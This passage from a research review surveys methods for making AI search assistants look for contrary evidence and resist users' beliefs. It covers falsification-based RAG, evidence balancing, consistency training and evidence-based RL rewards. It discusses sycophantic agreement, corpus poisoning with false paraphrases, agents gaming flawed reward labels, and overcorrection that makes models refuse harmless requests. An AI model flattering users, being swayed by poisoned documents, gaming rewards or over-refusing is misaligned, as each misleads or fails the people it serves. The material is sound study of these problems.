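5. The language model rewrites a falsified draft using both sets of passages. Otherwise the draft stands.

Ravishankara tested FVA-RAG on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that tend to attract misconceptions, such as whether doctors should use a defibrillator on a patient whose heart has flatlined, which guidelines advise against. The baselines were Self-RAG and CRAG, two earlier methods that check the documents they retrieve but don't deliberately look for refutations. All three methods used GPT-4o and could search at most twice per question. FVA-RAG answered 79.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 71.1% for Self-RAG and 71.4% for CRAG. With a second collection that contained more counter-evidence, the figures were 80.1%, 72.2% and 73.9%.

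The search for refutations probably doesn't explain all of FVA-RAG's gain over Self-RAG. On 21 questions about myths and fairytales, FVA-RAG gave 18 right answers and Self-RAG gave 10, but FVA-RAG rewrote only five of its drafts. At least three of the eight extra right answers must therefore have come from first drafts it never changed.

Step 4 also measures whether a passage contradicts the draft, not how strong the passage is as evidence. A spokesperson's denial that the company is hiding losses contradicts the draft more directly than the auditor's letter does, but a company would probably issue that denial whether or not it was true. One such passage alone could trigger a rewrite.

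### Sorting and balancing what the search found

*LLM-based Corroborating and Refuting Evidence Retrieval for Scientific Claim Verification* (Wang, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) describes CIBER, a system that leaves the search unchanged and sorts the papers found. CIBER asks a language model whether each paper shows that a claim is true, then whether it shows that the claim is false, and then repeats both questions in different wording. It asks each version ten times, reverses the answers to the "false" versions and combines all the answers into a verdict of support, refute or neutral. It can then show the user the clearest papers on each side.

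Wang and colleagues tested CIBER on 240 abstracts about two claims, that human activity causes climate change and that vaccines cause autism. ChatGPT had written half of them. With GPT-4, CIBER classified 66.7% correctly, compared with 56.3% for ordinary RAG. Asking whether the claim was false added very little, since GPT-4 scored 66.0% with the "true" questions alone. CIBER can't classify a paper that the search never found, so it would help our analyst only if the auditor's letter was already among the results.

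Yang and colleagues showed that adding true but one-sided documents to a collection can sway a model's answers. They also tested a defence in which a small model labels the top 20 search results as for, against or neutral. The system then gives the language model the two highest-ranked documents for each side and one neutral document, looking as far down as the fiftieth result if either side has fewer than two. It also warns the language model that the documents may lean one way and tells it to weigh the strongest evidence on both sides.

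To measure the effect, another model scored each answer to the 210 controversial questions as +1 (for), 0 (neutral) or −1 (against). The table shows the average scores for Claude Opus 4.8 with the one-sided additions at their highest level.

| What the model received | Added documents were in favour | Added documents were against |
|---|---|---|
| Top five search results | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five search results and the warning | +0.256 | −0.291 |
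| Balanced documents | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Balanced documents and the warning | +0.024 | +0.019 |

Most of the improvement came from changing the documents. The warning alone did little, because a model can't use evidence it hasn't received. The full defence also clearly reduced the slant in seven of eight comparisons with other companies' models.

An average close to 0 does not prove that each answer was balanced, since answers strongly for and strongly against would cancel out. The small model labelled 90.5% of the added documents correctly, but most of its errors confused the two sides, which is the mistake that matters most here. Even so, the fixed quota helps against belief-confirming selection, because nothing the analyst says can change the two-to-two split as long as the top fifty results contain two documents for each side.

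### Treating the user's explanation as one candidate

Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, present a system for diagnosing technical faults that separates what users observed from what they believe. If a user writes that a pump hums but won't start and that a valve must be faulty, the system records the hum as an observation and the valve as one possible cause. It lists other causes, works out what observation would weaken the leading one, and asks the user a question that could help to decide between them. After each informative answer, it updates its list:

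new weight of a cause = old weight × fit with the answer ÷ total of (old weight × fit) for all causes

This has the same form as Bayesian updating, but the weights are only rough judgements of plausibility. The system lets each answer favour one cause over another by a factor of at most 2, so that no single answer settles the matter too early.

The method resembles Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, except that the system also seeks new evidence. In the company case, it would consider whether the company hid losses, made an accounting mistake or kept sound accounts, then look for the file that best distinguishes between these possibilities.

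Marozzo and Liò tested the system on 100 faults that people had solved on technical forums. A language model played the user without seeing the solution, and an automatic judge scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched the reported cause. The system averaged 79.2. The best baseline, a model that reasoned and asked its own questions, averaged 72.8, and a model that answered directly averaged 67.3. The confidence intervals for the system and the best baseline overlap, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Without the step that looks for observations against the leading cause, the system's average fell to 74.0.

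In a much smaller test of misleading users, Marozzo and Liò added a plausible but wrong explanation from the user to each of ten cases. The average score fell from 80 to 76, and the system adopted the user's explanation in two cases. They did not test any other method on the misleading versions, so the results don't show that the design resists a user's suggestion better than an ordinary assistant would.

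### Two prompts borrowed from psychology

An assistant that chooses its own searches may also favour its own guesses. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri and colleagues adapted Wason's number game to measure this. In each game, a model has up to 45 rounds to work out a hidden rule, such as "all prime numbers", which varies from game to game. Each round, it states a guess and tests three numbers. The researchers ran 80 games with each of eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice, once with a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and once without.

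The researchers used Wason's ratio of incompatible tests, which don't fit the current guess, to compatible tests, which do. With standard instructions, all eleven models favoured compatible tests, with ratios from 0.14 to 0.72. The models' success rates in finding the rule ranged from 6% of games (Qwen3-8B without reasoning) to 73% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Success tended to be higher where the ratio was higher.

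Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick one property of its last example and reverse it. After the ascending sequence 2-4-6, it might try 6-4-2. Dual-Goal asks the model to find two rules at once, one for sequences called DAX and one for all the others, called MED. The feedback is then "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no, so a sequence that fails the original rule becomes an example of the other rule.

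The table gives simple averages of the models' results.

| Instructions | Success, six models with reasoning | Ratio | Success, five models without reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42% | 0.30 | 19% | 0.44 |
| Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 0.46 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Dual-Goal | 57% | 0.65 | 13% | 0.46 |

Jhaveri and colleagues summarize the benefit as a rise in average success from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the average for the two prompts among the six models with reasoning, but not the results for all eleven models. Without reasoning, Think-in-Opposites raised success slightly and Dual-Goal lowered it.

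Reasoning raised success without making the models test their guesses more critically. In reasoning mode, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that reasons better will also search more fairly.

These results may not carry over to a search for documents. The game's hidden rules are mostly broad, so compatible tests seldom expose a wrong guess. Klayman and Ha showed that such tests can work much better when the thing being investigated is rare, as hidden losses probably are. The models all date from 2025 or earlier. The game also has no user who favours an answer, so the ratio measures how a model treats its own guess rather than an analyst's.

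### Training the habit into a model

Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models to test their guesses without a special prompt. They recorded 1,600 games played with Think-in-Opposites, which gave 72,000 proposed tests and the reasoning behind them. They then trained Qwen3 models to produce these tests from the standard instructions. A model trained on its own games did about as well as it had with the prompt. The smallest model improved most when trained on the largest model's games, almost tripling its success rate. The training lowered scores on a set of school maths problems by at most 2%.

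The habit partly carried over to a different task, the Blicket test, which psychologists designed to study how children learn about causes. The player puts objects on a machine to find out which ones switch it on, and by what rule. Models trained only on the number game did better on this test than untrained models, but worse than untrained models given a Think-in-Opposites prompt written for the task. With that prompt, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 57% to 86%.

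The researchers also tested whether the training helped models correct their own mistakes in mathematics. Whenever a model gave a wrong answer, they told it so and let it try again, up to five times. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the trained Qwen3-8B solved 60%, compared with 33% for the untrained version. On a harder set called Beyond AIME, it solved 40%, compared with 30%. The trained Qwen3-32B gained 7 points on AIME and 2 on Beyond AIME, but these gains could be due to chance.

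In the maths test, the researchers told the models that they were wrong, so the result shows that the smaller model became better at abandoning a failed approach, but not that it looked for signs of failure by itself. Jhaveri and colleagues leave question answering and other practical tasks to future work. Since users tend to like agreement, later training on their ratings might also weaken the habit.

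### Making answers independent of the user's view

Consistency training addresses the user's influence more directly by teaching a model to respond the same way whether or not a request contains an irrelevant remark. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) first had a model answer multiple-choice questions without a user's opinion. They then added a remark from the user favouring a wrong answer, and trained the model to give its original response anyway.

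After this training, Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong answer 79.5% of the time, up from 67.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 86.0% to 89.2%. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by about one point, up for Gemma and down for Gemini. In a second version, Irpan and colleagues trained the model's internal activity to stay the same when they added the remark, which reduced sycophancy about as well.

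Training the model on its own answers matters. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5, Gemini's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, improved on the method. Instead of copying a fixed answer, the model writes a new answer to the question with the remark. An untrained copy of the model, which sees only the question, then rates how likely it would have been to write each word:

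difference = log(probability for the model that saw the remark) − log(probability for the copy that didn't)

Suppose the remark makes the model 80% likely to write a certain word, while the copy is 20% likely to write it. The difference in log probability is log 4, or about 1.39, and training makes the word less likely. Because the model keeps writing new answers, it trains on the mistakes it currently makes.

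Across three models, this method reduced how often they gave the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while the older method reduced it to 11.2%. It also largely avoided the older method's side effects, which in one case included a 28-point drop on a maths test.

Both studies used multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how consistency training would affect a search. A developer could try training the assistant to choose the same files whether or not the analyst states a suspicion. But the method assumes that the model behaves well when nobody states a view, as Irpan and colleagues acknowledge. If the assistant's neutral search misses the auditor's letter, the training would teach it to miss the letter regardless of what the user believes.

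In both studies the user's suggestion was always wrong, so a model could score well just by avoiding whatever the user suggests. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which a model trained on maths problems where the user's answer was always right learned to confirm wrong answers too. A safer training set would include users who are right, users who are wrong and users who give no view, and the developer would measure accuracy separately for each group.

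### Rewarding an agent for the evidence it finds

Many search agents are trained with reinforcement learning, and the reward usually depends on the final answer. *SIGHT* (2026) adds a smaller reward of 0.2 if the passages an agent marks as evidence contain the known right answer, even when the agent's answer is wrong. This encourages the agent to find the right answer but gives it no reason to find good evidence against it.

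In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, can make agents easier to mislead. They added eight paraphrases of a false claim to a large collection of Wikipedia passages and left the original source in place. Qwen2.5-7B then switched to the false claim on 58.8% of the questions it had answered correctly before, and the rate rose to 67.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The paraphrases filled the top search results, and the agents stopped searching before they reached the original source.

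EchoSpec trains agents on altered versions of the collection. Some versions contain extra copies of a true or false claim, some have changes to the source's content, and some omit the source. The reward depends on the answer and on whether the agent found the source.

| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gives the right answer after finding the source | +1 |
| Gives the right answer without finding the source | +0.25 |
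| Declines to answer when the source is missing | +1 |
| Declines to answer when the source is available | 0 |
| Gives a wrong answer | −0.1 |

The agent also earns a bonus of up to 0.45 for finding the source and the pages that lead to it, whatever it then answers. Because the bonus is the same for every answer, it doesn't encourage guessing. Once the agent has found the source, answering earns more on average than declining if its chance *p* of being right satisfies:

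*p* − 0.1 × (1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 1/11 ≈ 9%

With EchoSpec, the model switched to the false claim on only 28.9% of questions, and it found the source in 25.8% of searches, up from 7.1%. It made at least three searches in 61% of cases with eight false copies, compared with 49% when the collection was unaltered. But accuracy with eight false copies was still only 16.7%.

The bonus for finding evidence contributed little by itself. In a direct comparison of single training runs, the model switched to the false claim on 29.1% of questions without the bonus and 32.4% with it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Before reinforcement learning, the model had also been trained on example searches that continued past the copies, and these mattered much more. Without them, it switched on 69.4% of questions. Reinforcement can only strengthen what an agent already does at least occasionally,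 so a reward for contrary evidence may have little effect on an agent that never looks for it.

Yang, Zeng and Li did not vary the user's view. No published reward seems to penalize an agent for selecting different evidence for users with different beliefs, so the design below is an untested proposal.

A trainer would take one question and one collection, and label the strong evidence on each side in advance. "Strong" might mean a likelihood ratio of at least 4 or at most 1/4. The agent would then search for two users with opposite views. It would earn credit for showing each user the strong evidence against that user's view, and would lose credit if its selection changed with the view. Weak contrary evidence, such as the spokesperson's denial, would earn nothing. The simplest version is:

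reward = average share of strong opposing files shown − share of the selection that differs between users

In the company case, suppose two of the supporting files and three of the contrary files are strong, and the assistant shows five files. One analyst suspects hidden losses and the other trusts the accounts.

| What the assistant shows | Strong opposing files shown to the suspicious analyst | Strong opposing files shown to the trusting analyst | Share of the selection that differs | Reward |
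|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five files that agree with the user | 0% | 0% | 100% | −1 |
| Five files that disagree with the user | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| The same five incriminating files for both | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.5 |
| The five strong files for both | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1 |

As in the paired test, neither part is enough by itself. Together, they require the assistant to show the auditor's letter to the suspicious analyst and the manager's email to the trusting one, and to make the same selection for both. The assistant therefore does best by showing both documents to both analysts.

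Two searches for the same user will differ somewhat by chance, so the penalty should apply only to differences larger than chance would produce. The trainer should score the files the agent showed, because a corrected estimate like that of Xiao and colleagues would hide the behaviour the reward is meant to change.

The agent must also be able to earn full credit when no strong contrary evidence exists, or it will learn to present weak evidence as strong. A trainer could remove the files with strong contrary evidence from some collections and reward the agent for reporting that it looked and found no strong evidence. EchoSpec suggests that this is hard to learn. Its agents declined to answer in 37.6% of cases when the source was missing, but also in 27.8% when it was there.

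Reliable labels are probably the hardest requirement to meet. People and models often disagree about which side a document supports, let alone how strongly, and an agent in training may learn to exploit any consistent error in the labels. Old investigations with known outcomes would help, because experts could judge which documents had been decisive.

### The cost of looking for the other side

The extra work varies greatly between methods. On a graphics processor, Yang and colleagues' balancing step took about 1.5% as long as writing the answer. CIBER sends a language model at least four questions, ten times each, so checking all 400 company files would take at least 16,000 calls. Marozzo and Liò's system gave users an average of 5.2 questions per fault. In a trial, ten people rated its speed 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for a direct answer, but they preferred it overall. That kind of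 delay would be reasonable for an analyst about to accuse a company of fraud, but not for someone checking a shop's opening hours.

Requiring an assistant to include contrary evidence can also give weak evidence too much prominence. If it must show two documents per side, it will pick the two most relevant ones for each, however weak they are. If our analyst's suspicion is right and the only contrary files are a press release and a cheerful staff newsletter, the assistant would show both beside the two best incriminating files.

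Overcorrection is a more serious problem, because it can make an assistant reject true hypotheses. Some researchers reduce sycophancy by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that the pattern it tested affected agreement in general. When users worded their requests neutrally, the model was sycophantic in only 5% of cases before steering, yet steering reduced its agreement with correct factual statements by 30%. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, argue that no single strength of steering suits every question, and combine several instead. Their method might reduce the influence of a leading question on the answer, but it can't supply a document that the search missed.

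Consistency training can also overcorrect. When Irpan and colleagues used it to make Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse disguised harmful requests, the model also began to refuse harmless requests that looked similar. On one test, the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. The researchers expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training would reduce the problem.

FVA-RAG's results suggest when a search for refutations might do more harm than good. With the second collection, Self-RAG answered 590 of the 817 questions correctly and 227 incorrectly. FVA-RAG got 124 of those 227 right (55%) but got 60 of the 590 wrong (10%). Suppose these two rates stayed the same on other questions, and let *p* be the share that Self-RAG answers correctly. Switching to FVA-RAG would then help only if:

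0.55 × (1 − *p*) > 0.10 × *p*, or *p* < about 84%

Some of the difference between the two methods came from their first drafts, and the rates would probably change with the questions. TruthfulQA consists largely of questions that are easy to get wrong, whereas a competent analyst's suspicions may often be right. A developer who tests a method only on users with false beliefs could make the assistant less accurate for everyone else without noticing.
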